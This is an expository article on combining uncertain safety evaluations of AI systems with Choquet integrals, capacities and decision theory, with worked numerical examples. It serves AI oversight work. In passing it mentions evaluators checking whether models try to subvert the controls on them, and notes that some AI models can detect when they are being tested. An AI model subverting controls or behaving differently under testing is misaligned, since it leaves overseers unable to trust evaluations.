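# Choquet integrals for combining uncertain safety evaluations of an AI system

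## The problem of turning several safety evaluations into one score

A safety evaluation of an AI system estimates how likely the system is to cause harm and how bad that harm could be. Several organisations may evaluate the same system, and they seldom fully agree. A developer, regulator or customer acting on their findings still has to make one decision, whether to deploy the system or hold it back. This requires a rule for combining the findings into one score or grade.

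The obvious way to combine several safety evaluations into one score is to average them. Decision theory and mathematical finance offer many other rules. A large family of these uses the Choquet integral, an average that weights events by a capacity (a measure of likelihood whose values need not add up as probabilities do). Economists used these tools to describe people who do not know the odds they face, and finance researchers later used them to study how rating agencies grade bonds. No published work appears to apply the rating theory to AI systems, so any application to AI evaluators for now only illustrates theorems that mathematicians proved for other purposes.

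### One system, several evaluators

Outside testers used to have little access to frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their day. They often got only the finished version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some evaluations are still done without the developer's help. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists several on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, along with a larger number done in partnership with companies.

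In the autumn of 2026 two leading developers gave evaluators more access. Anthropic has started to give METR "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's Claude models, and the company was in early talks with others. METR's six-member team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, though Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

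A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments overlap only partly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six from Apollo has four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR searches the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) for misbehaviour that internal tests may have missed. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

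Transluce has the shortest assignment, at six weeks. Its staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and they review the company's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that this access is not comparable to an employee's and that Transluce may not publish results on unreleased models. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such arrangements have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them.

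Evaluators with such different views of a system can reach different conclusions without any of them making a mistake. Even one evaluator's findings can rest on very different evidence from one month to the next. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic held a veto over publication. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data.

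METR also partly disagreed with Anthropic in that November review. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In an earlier report, Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR was criticizing the argument there, without proposing a higher probability. Somebody has to convert verdicts such as "low" and "plausible" into numbers before a scoring rule can combine them, and that conversion may well be the least reliable step.

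### States, losses and expected loss

A *state* is a full description of how the system's deployment turns out. Each state has a *loss*, a number from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst harm under consideration). An evaluator supplies a *probability measure*, which is an assignment of probabilities to the states that totals 1. The *expected loss* under that measure is the sum of each state's loss multiplied by its probability. A *score* is any single number that a rule produces from the losses and the evaluators' probabilities, and a higher score always means a worse system.

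A small made-up example shows most of the difficulties. Deployment can end in four states, and evaluators A and B disagree about how likely each state is.

| State | Loss | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.850 |
| Minor harm | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| Serious harm | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.080 |
| Severe harm | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
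| **Expected loss** | | **0.071** | **0.052** | **0.0615** |

The sum for A is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.14 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.071, and for B it is 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.052. A's higher total indicates greater concern overall, but the two totals come mostly from different levels of harm. Serious harm contributes 0.056 to A's total, nearly four fifths of it, while severe harm contributes 0.040 to B's, more than three quarters. A's probability for serious harm is seven times B's, but its probability for severe harm is a quarter of B's.

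Which evaluator is more pessimistic depends on the losses people chose. If serious harm had a loss of 0.2 instead of 0.4, A's expected loss would drop to 0.043 and B's to 0.048, making B the more pessimistic. The two expected losses are equal when serious harm has a loss of about 0.24. Someone who saw only the evaluators' totals, without their probabilities, could not tell that the ranking was so sensitive to this choice.

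The average, 0.0615, also hides the disagreement between A and B. A puts the probability of severe harm at one in a hundred, and B puts it at one in twenty-five. Two evaluators who both held the probabilities in the last column would agree on one in forty, and their average would still be 0.0615. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to deploy, because B may have seen evidence that A did not have, and a further test aimed at severe harm could be very useful.

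Averaging gives the correct expected loss, 0.0615, if exactly one of the evaluators is right and the reader thinks each is equally likely to be right. But a reader with no track record for either evaluator on severe harm has no evidence to support equal weights.

### Risk and ambiguity

Economists use *risk* for uncertainty with known probabilities, as with a fair die, and *ambiguity* for uncertainty about which probabilities are right. The distinction comes from Frank Knight, who held in 1921 that numerical probabilities do not apply when a person lacks statistical frequencies, the event is in some sense unique, or the decision is important and made once and for all. Severe harm from a new kind of AI system fits that description rather well.

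In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg proposed bets that would reveal whether the distinction affects behaviour, which had been in doubt until then. The best-known version uses an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. EconPort, an economics teaching site, gives the stake as $100.

A player first chooses between a bet on red, which wins with probability 1/3, and a bet on black, which wins with an unknown probability between 0 and 2/3. Many people choose red. The player then chooses between a bet that pays on red or yellow and one that pays on black or yellow. Many of the same people choose black or yellow, which has a known probability of 2/3 because black and yellow together always make up 60 of the 90 balls.

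No probability measure fits both choices. If the player picks red over black because red seems more likely, then P(red) > P(black). Adding P(yellow) to both sides gives P(red or yellow) > P(black or yellow), which contradicts the second choice. Together, the choices violate what the statistician Leonard Savage named the sure-thing principle. Within each choice, yellow pays the same under either bet, so its payoff should not affect the decision.

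Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He reported that most people preferred the known odds in a related version with two urns, based on many responses gathered "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and he pointed to similar results from a nearly identical experiment by J. S. Chipman. People have disputed what the pattern means ever since. Ellsberg mentions the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's view that such people need more drill in Savage's axioms. Ellsberg answered that many otherwise reasonable people break the axioms after reflection and do not wish to obey them.

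*Aggregate then evaluate* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025) adapts the urn problem and counts 61 possible compositions, one for each number of black balls from 0 to 60. Averaging over all 61 with equal weights gives black a probability of exactly 1/3, the same as red. An averaging rule therefore ranks the two bets equally. It treats a probability known from counting the balls the same as one assumed by taking the midpoint of the possible values, which is how the 0.025 for severe harm in the example was obtained.

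A follower of Savage would say that this is as it should be, and that the reader of A's and B's findings ought to form a personal probability that each is right, then average. This is a respectable position, and anyone who can do this doesn't need the rest of the theory. But Savage's axioms govern the choices of one person. They provide no way to derive one probability measure from two organisations that hold different ones, even if each organisation is internally consistent. A public body that has to justify its score to others may also be reluctant to base it on an official's private weights. For such a body, the spread between 0.01 and 0.04 is part of the finding, and it needs a rule that can take that spread into account.

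### What an axiom does

Many scoring rules are possible. The score could be the highest expected loss, the highest probability that any evaluator gives to severe harm, or the average expected loss plus a penalty for disagreement. Comparing such rules one example at a time could go on indefinitely. An axiom states a condition that a scoring rule must meet for every possible loss, so a single counterexample is enough to eliminate a rule.

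Under *monotonicity*, a system that does at least as much harm as another in every state must not get a better score. Hardly anyone would object to that, but scoring systems by expected loss plus two standard deviations violates it. Many engineers would find this rule natural, and it seems suitably cautious about variable outcomes. If losses run from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst harm, a system that causes the worst harm in half of all cases and no harm in the rest has an expected loss of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it scores 1.5. A system that causes the worst harm every time has an expected loss of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, so it scores 1. Since lower scores are better, the rule ranks the second system as safer.

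Several axioms together can rule out all but one family of rules for combining evaluations, which is how Choquet integrals come into the subject. But the strength of this argument depends on the reasons for each axiom. A condition that is reasonable for one kind of object may be arbitrary for another, so it matters where the axioms come from.

Credit rating is a promising source of methods because rating agencies have nearly the same problem. A bond can lose anything from none to all of its face value, so its loss as a fraction of face value also runs from 0 to 1. The agency converts that uncertain loss into one of a few ordered grades, often calculating under several probability measures at once. *Rating Criteria, Risk Measures, and Risk Consistency* (Guo, Wang and colleagues) describes the two main approaches. Standard and Poor's and Fitch rely primarily on the probability of default, while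 Moody's relies primarily on expected loss.

Default probability and expected loss both have close counterparts for AI systems, and the example shows a weakness in each. The counterpart of default is any incident at all, to which A gives a probability of 0.20 and B of 0.10. Those probabilities would stay the same if every minor harm became severe. Expected loss does depend on severity, but it ignores how widely losses vary. Under B's probabilities, the system has an expected loss of 0.052, the same as a system that causes a harm of exactly 0.052 every time. Guo and colleagues make this criticism of expected loss in general and propose conditions for a more prudent rating. One is that a loss which every risk-averse investor considers riskier should not get the better grade. Another is that a larger pool of similar assets should not rate worse than a smaller one, and a third is that a mixture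 of two assets should not rate worse than the worse of the two.

These conditions are candidates for AI systems and need checking before anyone adopts them. The probability measures in Guo and colleagues' framework belong to economic scenarios that exclude one another, such as a boom and a recession, and all derive from one overall probability. A and B do not share such a source. They assign different probabilities to the same four outcomes of the same deployment, so a theorem whose proof relies on separate scenarios may fail for them. AI systems also differ from bonds in that some AI models can detect when they are being tested.

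## Capacities and the Choquet integral

A capacity can record the disagreement between A and B that an average hides. An *event* is any set of states, such as "serious or severe harm". A *capacity* ν assigns each event a number from 0 to 1, with 0 for the impossible event and 1 for the set of all states. An event never gets a lower number than any event it contains. Unlike a probability measure, a capacity need not be additive, so when two events cannot both happen, the number for "one or the other" can differ from the sum of their numbers.

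A medical case shows why someone might want to violate additivity. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, put the details of John, a hypothetical 70-year-old smoker, into five online heart disease calculators. His estimated ten-year risk ranged from 25% to 53%. A cautious insurer selling him health cover would use 0.53 for heart disease. If it also sold him a pension, which costs more if he stays healthy, it would use 0.75 for no heart disease. The two numbers total 1.28, and the excess over 1 equals the gap between the highest and lowest estimates.

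### Computing the integral level by level

Expected loss needs a new definition when a capacity replaces the probability measure. Gustave Choquet supplied one in 1953. It builds on a way of computing ordinary expected loss that divides the loss into layers. In the example with evaluators A and B, the layers run from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.4 to 1. Minor harm fills only the lowest layer, serious harm fills the lower two, and severe harm fills all three. The ordinary expected loss is the sum, over the layers, of each layer's thickness times the probability that the loss fills it.

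| Layer of loss | Thickness | Event that fills it | A | B | Higher of the two | Thickness × higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | Any harm | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 | Serious or severe harm | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 | Severe harm | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| **Score** | | | **0.071** | **0.052** | | **0.089** |

The scores for A and B match the expected losses computed state by state. The *Choquet integral* is the same sum with likelihoods taken from a capacity ν. For losses between 0 and 1, it is the integral of ν(loss > t) from t = 0 to t = 1.

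The last column uses the *event-wise worst case*, a capacity that assigns each event the highest probability any evaluator gives it. Its score of 0.089 is higher than both expected losses because it uses A's figures for the lower two layers and B's figure for the top one.

Siniscalchi's *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* gives an equivalent formula that expresses the Choquet integral as a weighted average over states. Each state's weight is the amount by which the capacity rises when that state is added to the set of all worse states. Here the weights are 0.04 for severe harm, 0.11 for serious harm, 0.05 for minor harm and 0.80 for no incident. They total 1, and the weighted average loss is 0.089.

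But neither evaluator holds these probabilities, and no weighted average of the two produces them. An average assigns 0.80 to no incident only if A gets all the weight, which would make the probability of severe harm 0.01. Defending 0.089 as a forecast requires believing B about severe harm and A about everything milder. That could be sensible if B specialises in catastrophic failures, but the rule combines their probabilities this way whether or not B does.

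The weights also depend on how the loss ranks the states. If serious harm were the worst state, its weight would be 0.14 instead of 0.11. Specifying a capacity on four states therefore takes more than four weights. A capacity assigns a number to each of 16 events, and 14 of those numbers can be chosen, compared with three for a probability measure. Taking the highest reported probability of each event is one way to choose them. *The randomly distorted Choquet integrals with respect to a G-randomly distorted capacity* (2025) considers a team of risk analysts who agree on the capacity but disagree about which risk measure to apply, whereas A and B disagree about the likelihoods themselves.

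### Schmeidler's theorem

The Choquet integral follows from general conditions on a score, so it is more than an arbitrary formula. *Integral representation without additivity* (Schmeidler, 1986) identifies the main condition, comonotonic additivity. Two losses are *comonotonic* if they never move in opposite directions from one state to another. For example, harm to a system's users and harm to bystanders are comonotonic if neither falls as a deployment goes from no incident to severe harm. A score is *comonotonic additive* if the score of the sum of any two comonotonic losses equals the sum of their scores.

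Van Oosten and Wang restate the theorem for scores that are also monotone and normalised, meaning that a guaranteed loss of 1 gets a score of 1. A score meets all three conditions if and only if it is the Choquet integral for some capacity.

The example shows why the conditions lead to the integral. Write [E] for a loss of 1 if event E happens and 0 otherwise. The loss in the example is then

0.1 × [any harm] + 0.3 × [serious or severe harm] + 0.6 × [severe harm].

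These three pieces are comonotonic, so the score of the whole is the sum of their scores. A loss is also comonotonic with itself, so doubling it doubles the score, and monotonicity extends this to every positive multiple. We can therefore take the factors 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 outside the scores. Writing ν(E) for the score of each [E] then gives the sum in the table. ν is a capacity because the score is monotone and normalised.

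The three conditions leave only the capacity to choose. If scores had to add for all losses, comonotonic or not, the scores of mutually exclusive events would have to add, and the score would reduce to expected loss under a single probability measure. Ambiguity can affect the score only because the scores of some pairs of losses need not add.

### Hedging and Ellsberg's urn

The reason for the exemption comes from the decision model in Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989). According to Gilboa and Marinacci, Schmeidler had in mind two coins, one that extensive tests have shown to be fair and one that nobody has tested, and wasn't trying to explain Ellsberg's results. A follower of Savage would probably give heads a probability of one half for both coins, but would do so for the untested one "with a shrug of one's shoulders", as Gilboa and Marinacci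 put it.

Under the standard axiom of *independence*, a person who prefers bet f to bet g must also prefer a mixture of f and any third bet h to the same mixture of g and h. Suppose someone finds a bet on heads and a bet on tails equally attractive for the untested coin. If they toss the fair coin to decide which bet to hold, their chance of winning is exactly one half, however biased the untested coin is. This mixture removes the ambiguity, so a cautious person may well prefer it to either bet alone, which would violate independence.

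Mixing two bets can hedge in this way when one does well where the other does badly. Schmeidler therefore kept independence only for comonotonic bets. Together with the other standard axioms, this weaker condition implies that a person chooses as if maximising a Choquet integral of utility, for one capacity and one utility function.

The model can accommodate Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. In Ellsberg's colours, Siniscalchi's capacity for this problem assigns 1/3 to red, 0 each to black and yellow, 1/3 each to red or black and red or yellow, and 2/3 to black or yellow. If a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the value of a bet is the capacity of its winning colours. A bet on red is then worth more than a bet on black (1/3 against 0), and a bet on black or yellow is worth more than a bet on red or yellow (2/3 against 1/3).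 No probability measure fits both choices. A fair coin toss between a bet on black and a bet on yellow is worth 1/3, although each bet alone is worth 0.

Restricting independence to comonotonic bets excludes the more obvious hedges, but may not exclude all of them. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a person who is indifferent between utilities of (0, 10, 20) and (4, 10, 14) across three states. Both rise from the first state to the third, so comonotonic independence applies, and an even mixture must be as good as either. But the mixture gives (2, 10, 17), which varies less than (0, 10, 20), and some people would prefer it for that reason.

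The axiom has also performed poorly in experiments. Wakker, Erev and Weber, in *Comonotonic Independence*, found that it described people's choices no better than full independence did outside the classical counterexamples. They had expected it to do better. This is a problem for Choquet integrals as a theory of how people behave. It matters less to a regulator choosing a scoring rule, who needs good reasons for the rule but doesn't need it to match how people choose.

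### Submodular capacities and the worst case

For some capacities, the Choquet integral has a simpler meaning. Siniscalchi's capacity for the urn gives each event the lowest probability it could have, given what the player knows. The *core* of a capacity is the set of probability measures that give every event at least as high a value as the capacity does. For the urn, the core consists of all measures that give red a probability of 1/3.

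A capacity v is *supermodular* if v(E or F) + v(E and F) is at least v(E) + v(F) for all events E and F. Gilboa and Marinacci credit Schmeidler with showing that the Choquet integral of a supermodular capacity is the lowest expected value under any measure in the core. A bettor who uses the integral therefore behaves like someone who considers every possible urn and expects the least favourable one. Within the 1989 model, a person's capacity is supermodular if and only if they never dislike a mixture of two equally good bets.

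With harms, the least favourable measure gives the highest expected loss, so the capacity has to change. *Introduction to the Mathematics of Ambiguity* (Marinacci and Montrucchio, 2003) defines the *dual* of a capacity v as ν(E) = 1 − v(not E). The urn capacity gives black 0, but its dual gives black 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, the highest probability black could have. A cautious person would use 0 when black wins a prize and 2/3 when black brings a loss. The beliefs are the same in both cases, because the core is also the set of measures that give no event a higher probability than the dual does.

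A capacity is supermodular exactly when its dual is *submodular*. A capacity ν is submodular if ν(E or F) + ν(E and F) is at most ν(E) + ν(F). For losses, submodular capacities are the cautious ones, and their Choquet integral is the highest expected loss over the core. They are also the capacities for which the integral is a coherent risk measure, as *An axiomatic approach to default risk and model uncertainty in rating systems* (2023) notes. Applying a formula from the literature on gains to harms without taking the dual gives the best case instead of the worst.

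The Choquet integral gives the worst-case expected loss because the capacity ν is submodular, which means that a state adds no more to ν when it joins a larger event than when it joins a smaller event contained in it. Each state's weight in the integral is the amount it adds to ν as states join a growing event one at a time. The total weight on any event E therefore cannot exceed what its states would add if they joined one another without the rest, which is ν(E). The weights form a probability measure that assigns no event E more than ν(E), and no other such measure gives a higher expected loss.

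The event-wise worst case for A and B fails this test. The higher reported probabilities are 0.08 for "minor or severe harm" and 0.15 for "serious or severe harm", which total 0.23. They are 0.20 for the union of the two events, "any harm", and 0.04 for their overlap, "severe harm", which total 0.24. The capacity is therefore not submodular, a flaw that matters for risk aversion and diversification. The weights that produce the 0.089 put 0.09 on minor or severe harm, although neither evaluator puts it above 0.08. Among probability measures that don't exceed the higher reported probability for any event, the highest expected loss is 0.088. It occurs with probabilities of 0.81 for no incident, 0.04 for minor harm, 0.11 for serious harm and 0.04 for severe harm.

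The tiny gap of 0.001 is an instance of a general result. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) proves that the Choquet integral of a lower probability is only a lower bound on the worst-case expected value. For losses, this becomes an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2017) states when the bound is exact for every payoff. The lower probabilities must be the lowest values over some set of measures, and they must also be supermodular. A's and B's lower probabilities meet the first condition but not the second.

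A capacity can also lose information that an evaluator has. Gilboa and Marinacci give the example of a person who knows only that one state is at least twice as likely as another. An AI evaluator might likewise report only that serious harm is at least twice as likely as severe harm. If the only other possibility is that neither occurs, the report limits the probability of severe harm to 1/3 and sets no other upper limit below 1. A measure that assigns 0.3 to severe harm and 0 to serious harm satisfies this limit but contradicts the report. No capacity has a core containing exactly the measures consistent with the report, so a rule that uses such reports has to work with the set of measures directly.

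### Discounting an unreliable evaluator

Ellsberg, quoted by Siniscalchi, wrote that ambiguity depends on the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information". The event-wise worst case accounts for disagreement among evaluators, but it treats every report as reliable. A different capacity can allow for a single evaluator who may be unreliable.

*An axiomatic approach to ε-contamination* (2006) sets out behavioural axioms for a person who is almost certain of one probability measure but has a small fear that it is wrong, and who would then know nothing about the right one. Call the weight on that fear e. For losses, the capacity gives every possible event (1 − e) times its reported probability, plus e. It is submodular, since two events that exclude one another each get the extra e separately but get it only once together. The worst-case reading therefore applies, and the worst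 case puts the whole of e on the most harmful state:

score = (1 − e) × expected loss + e × maximum loss.

Suppose a regulator sets e at 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B. A's score is then 0.99 × 0.071 + 0.01 = 0.080, and B's is 0.95 × 0.052 + 0.05 = 0.099. These values of e make B's report the more worrying of the two, although it was the more reassuring before.

Half of B's new score comes from the discount and would remain even if B had reported no risk. An e of 0.05 has the same effect as raising B's probability of severe harm from 0.04 to 0.088. When the probabilities in a report are a few hundredths, an e of similar size can easily add more to the score than the findings do.

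The maximum loss also depends on which outcomes are on the list. If the worst listed harm were 0.4, the same e of 0.05 would add at most 0.02 to the score. A developer could lower its score by leaving out the worst outcomes, so the evaluators should not let the developer write the list alone.

Putting all of e on the worst state is a choice. *Choice under uncertainty with the best and worst in mind* (Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant, 2007) develops a more general version that allows for optimism as well as pessimism. It mixes a probability measure with a capacity that depends only on whether an event is impossible, possible or certain. If half of e goes to the worst outcome and half to the best, A scores 0.075 and B scores 0.074, so B's report is again slightly more reassuring.

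A track record would be the most persuasive evidence for the value of e. Suppose an evaluator's reports fail independently, each with probability e. To rule out an e of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need 59 reports in a row without a failure. Ruling out 0.01 would take 299. The embedded evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI began only in the autumn of 2026, so neither has a record that long. Failures would also be hard to identify, since a wrong report about severe harm may go unnoticed until the harm occurs.

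The regulator could instead work out e from its own officials' choices. The *matching probability* of an event is the known chance that a person regards as equivalent to it. Van Oosten and Wang's model uses a capacity to turn an ambiguous prospect into a single distribution before evaluating it. In this model, matching probabilities fully determine the part of a person's preferences that concerns ambiguity.

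In the contamination model, two answers are enough to find e. Suppose an official who has read B's report is indifferent between a penalty if any incident occurs and the same penalty with a known chance of 0.145. For a penalty if no incident occurs, the equivalent chance is 0.905. The two chances add up to 1.05, and e is the excess over 1, or 0.05. Asking about severe harm should give the same excess, and if it doesn't, the contamination model is wrong for that official. But the answers don't separate caution from distrust of B. An official who trusts B completely but hates uncertainty could give the same answers as one who minds uncertainty less but thinks B is careless.

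Critics can fairly object that e is arbitrary. Gilboa and Marinacci doubt that it is rational to base weighty decisions on "arbitrarily-chosen beliefs". They are criticizing people who pick a single probability measure for no good reason, but the objection applies equally to someone who picks 0.05 for e. The best reply is to find out how much depends on e before arguing about its value. If A's e is 0.01, B's report becomes more worrying than A's once B's e passes about 0.03, so the regulator only has to judge whether B is less reliable than that, and can give its reasons in public. If the regulator has no grounds for trusting one evaluator more than the other, it should use the same e for both. A's score then exceeds B's by 0.019 × (1 − e), so A's report is more worrying for every e below 1.

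## Evaluators as criteria and evaluators as probability models

So far, the capacities have assigned numbers to events such as severe harm, and the evaluators have supplied probabilities for those events. In multicriteria decision analysis, which combines ratings of one option on several criteria, the capacity instead assigns a weight to every set of criteria, and the Choquet integral uses these weights to average the ratings. Each evaluator can serve as a criterion, with its score for an AI system as the rating on that criterion.

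The formula is the same in both cases, so the two uses are easy to confuse. A capacity of 0.5 on severe harm describes how likely the harm is, while a capacity of 0.5 on a pair of evaluators describes how much their joint opinion counts. With a capacity on evaluators, each evaluator gives only one score, so a body that doesn't work with probabilities can take part. But the scores leave out much of what the evaluators know, such as the higher probability that B assigns to severe harm.

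### Weighting groups of evaluators

Suppose three evaluators score a system from 0 to 1. Evaluators 1 and 2 run almost the same tests, and both give 0.7. Evaluator 3 works separately and gives 0.2. The plain mean of 0.533 counts nearly the same finding twice.

A regulator who wants to avoid this could weight the groups as follows.

| Group of evaluators | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 0.45 |
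| 3 alone | 0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 0.95 |
| All three | 1 |

A group's weight is the overall score a system would get if every evaluator in the group gave it 1 and all the others gave it 0. Adding evaluator 2 to a group containing only evaluator 1 raises the weight by just 0.05, whereas adding evaluator 3 instead raises it by 0.50.

As with events, the integral adds up layers. All three evaluators give at least 0.2, so the lowest layer contributes 0.2 × 1. Only the duplicates give more than that, so the layer from 0.2 to 0.7 contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The Choquet score is 0.45, midway between the two findings. If the duplicates gave 0.2 and evaluator 3 gave 0.7, the mean would drop to 0.367, but the Choquet score would still be 0.45.

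The weights alone determine the combined score only when every evaluator gives 0 or 1, so the formula for scores in between needs a justification. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, describe the Choquet integral as a linear interpolation that uses as few of those 0-or-1 cases as possible. Marichal, in *An axiomatic approach of the discrete Choquet integral*, derives it from four conditions. Three are fairly natural: raising one score never lowers the combined score, rescaling all the scores rescales the combined score in the same way, and the weights have the meaning given above. The fourth requires the combined score to be linear in the weights, mainly to keep the model simple, which is a weaker reason than Schmeidler had for his axiom about hedging.

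*Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025) uses the Choquet integral to combine a language model's answers to six sub-tasks and judge whether one event caused another.

### Importance and interaction

An evaluator's weight on its own can be a poor guide to its importance. Evaluator 1 has a weight of 0.45 alone but adds only 0.05 once evaluator 2 is present. The *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages the weight an evaluator adds over every order in which the evaluators could join the group. Evaluator 1 adds 0.45 in the three orders where it precedes evaluator 2 and 0.05 in the other three, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Evaluator 2 has the same value. Evaluator 3 always adds 0.50, and the three values total 1.

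The *interaction index* of a pair of evaluators is the amount by which their joint contribution exceeds the sum of their separate contributions, averaged in a similar way over the groups they could join. For evaluators 1 and 2 it is 0.50 − 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.4, whether or not evaluator 3 is in the group. The other two pairs have an index of 0. Marichal holds that two positively correlated criteria should have a negative interaction, since each partly repeats the other.

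When evaluators interact only in pairs, the Choquet integral has a simple form, which Grabisch and Labreuche give in their survey. It is the average of the scores with the Shapley values as weights, minus half of each interaction index times the gap between that pair's scores. With s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the three scores, this gives

score = 0.25 s₁ + 0.25 s₂ + 0.5 s₃ + 0.2 |s₁ − s₂|.

The last term is zero when the duplicates agree, so an ordinary weighted mean with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 also gives 0.45. Preventing double counting therefore doesn't require a capacity, because lowering the duplicates' weights is enough.

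The capacity makes a difference when the duplicates disagree. If evaluator 1 gives 0.7 and the other two give 0.2, the weighted mean is 0.325 and the Choquet score is 0.425. The extra 0.1 comes from leaning towards the more alarming duplicate, not from redundancy. That may be wise if evaluator 1 found a danger that evaluator 2 missed, but a gap between near duplicates could just as easily mean that evaluator 1 made a mistake.

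Marichal distinguishes correlation, which anyone can check in a table of past scores, from *substitutability*, a decision maker's opinion that a high score on either criterion is nearly as good as a high score on both. For harms, one alarming report is nearly as bad as two. Correlation and substitutability both make the interaction negative, so we can't tell from an index of −0.4 whether the regulator was correcting for overlap or being cautious.

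A weighted mean fails when the importance of one criterion depends on the score for another. In Grabisch and Labreuche (2004), *Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA*, the director of a university compares students by their marks out of 20 in mathematics, statistics and languages. Among students with 16 in mathematics, the director prefers 11 in statistics and 9 in languages to 13 and 7, because a good mathematician is usually good at statistics. Among students with 6 in mathematics, the director prefers 13 and 7. A Choquet integral can fit both preferences, but a weighted mean can't, because it would have to give languages more weight than statistics in the first comparison and less in the second.

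Even so, a Choquet integral changes the weights only when the order of the scores changes. The 2010 survey varies the example so that statistics is always the best mark and languages the worst, whether mathematics is good or bad. The director's preferences still reverse, but the Choquet integral can't represent them. A regulator who wants to rely on evaluator 2 only when evaluator 1's score exceeds a threshold would have the same problem.

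### Special cases and fitting the weights

Several familiar rules are Choquet integrals with particular weights, as Marichal, in *Behavioral Analysis of Aggregation in Multicriteria Decision Aid*, sets out.

| Rule | Weight of a group | Result for 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The group's share of all evaluators | 0.533 |
| Highest score | 1 for any group | 0.7 |
| Median | 1 for two or more evaluators, otherwise 0 | 0.7 |
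| Lowest score | 1 only for all three | 0.2 |
| Evaluator 3 decides | 1 for any group that includes evaluator 3 | 0.2 |

The median and the other order statistics (the lowest score, the second lowest and so on) weight each group of evaluators only by its size, so they treat the duplicates like any other pair. The median, which is often used to guard against one faulty evaluator, lets the duplicates outvote evaluator 3 here.

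A general capacity on n evaluators requires 2ⁿ − 2 numbers, which is 6 for three evaluators, 510 for nine and more than 4 billion for 32. A *k-additive* capacity requires fewer because it excludes interactions among more than k evaluators. With k = 2, nine evaluators need 45 coefficients and 32 need 528. Grabisch and Labreuche think k = 2 is probably the best compromise between simplicity and flexibility. The three-evaluator example is 2-additive. Treating the evaluators within each group as interchangeable also reduces the number of coefficients, and three groups of three would then need 64.

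One way to find the weights is to ask officials about imaginary systems, such as one that evaluators 1 and 3 score as the worst possible and evaluator 2 scores as harmless. This becomes impractical as the number of evaluators grows, and people may struggle to judge such odd cases. Another way is to fit the weights to past cases by minimising the squared error between the Choquet score and the correct overall score, though this may have many solutions. The minimum-variance method needs only the officials' preferences between some systems, not correct scores. It picks the capacity closest to treating all evaluators alike from those that fit the preferences.

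Minimising the squared error requires cases with a known correct score, and Grabisch and Labreuche admit that decision makers usually don't have them. Such cases are especially scarce for severe harm from AI. Near duplicates create another problem, because the more closely two evaluators have agreed in the past, the less their past scores can help when they first seriously disagree. If evaluators 1 and 2 had given identical scores in every past case, the data would provide information only about the weight of the pair and the weight of evaluator 3. The other four weights, which determine what happens when evaluators 1 and 2 disagree, would never enter the calculation.

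### The need for a common scale

The layers make sense only if a 0.7 from one evaluator means the same as a 0.7 from another. Marichal cites a theorem showing that if each evaluator's zero point and unit are arbitrary, the only averaging rule that gives a meaningful result is to pick one evaluator and ignore the rest. Grabisch and Labreuche call a common scale a very strong assumption. In their example, few car buyers could say whether a fuel consumption of 5 litres per 100 km is better than a top speed of 200 km/h.

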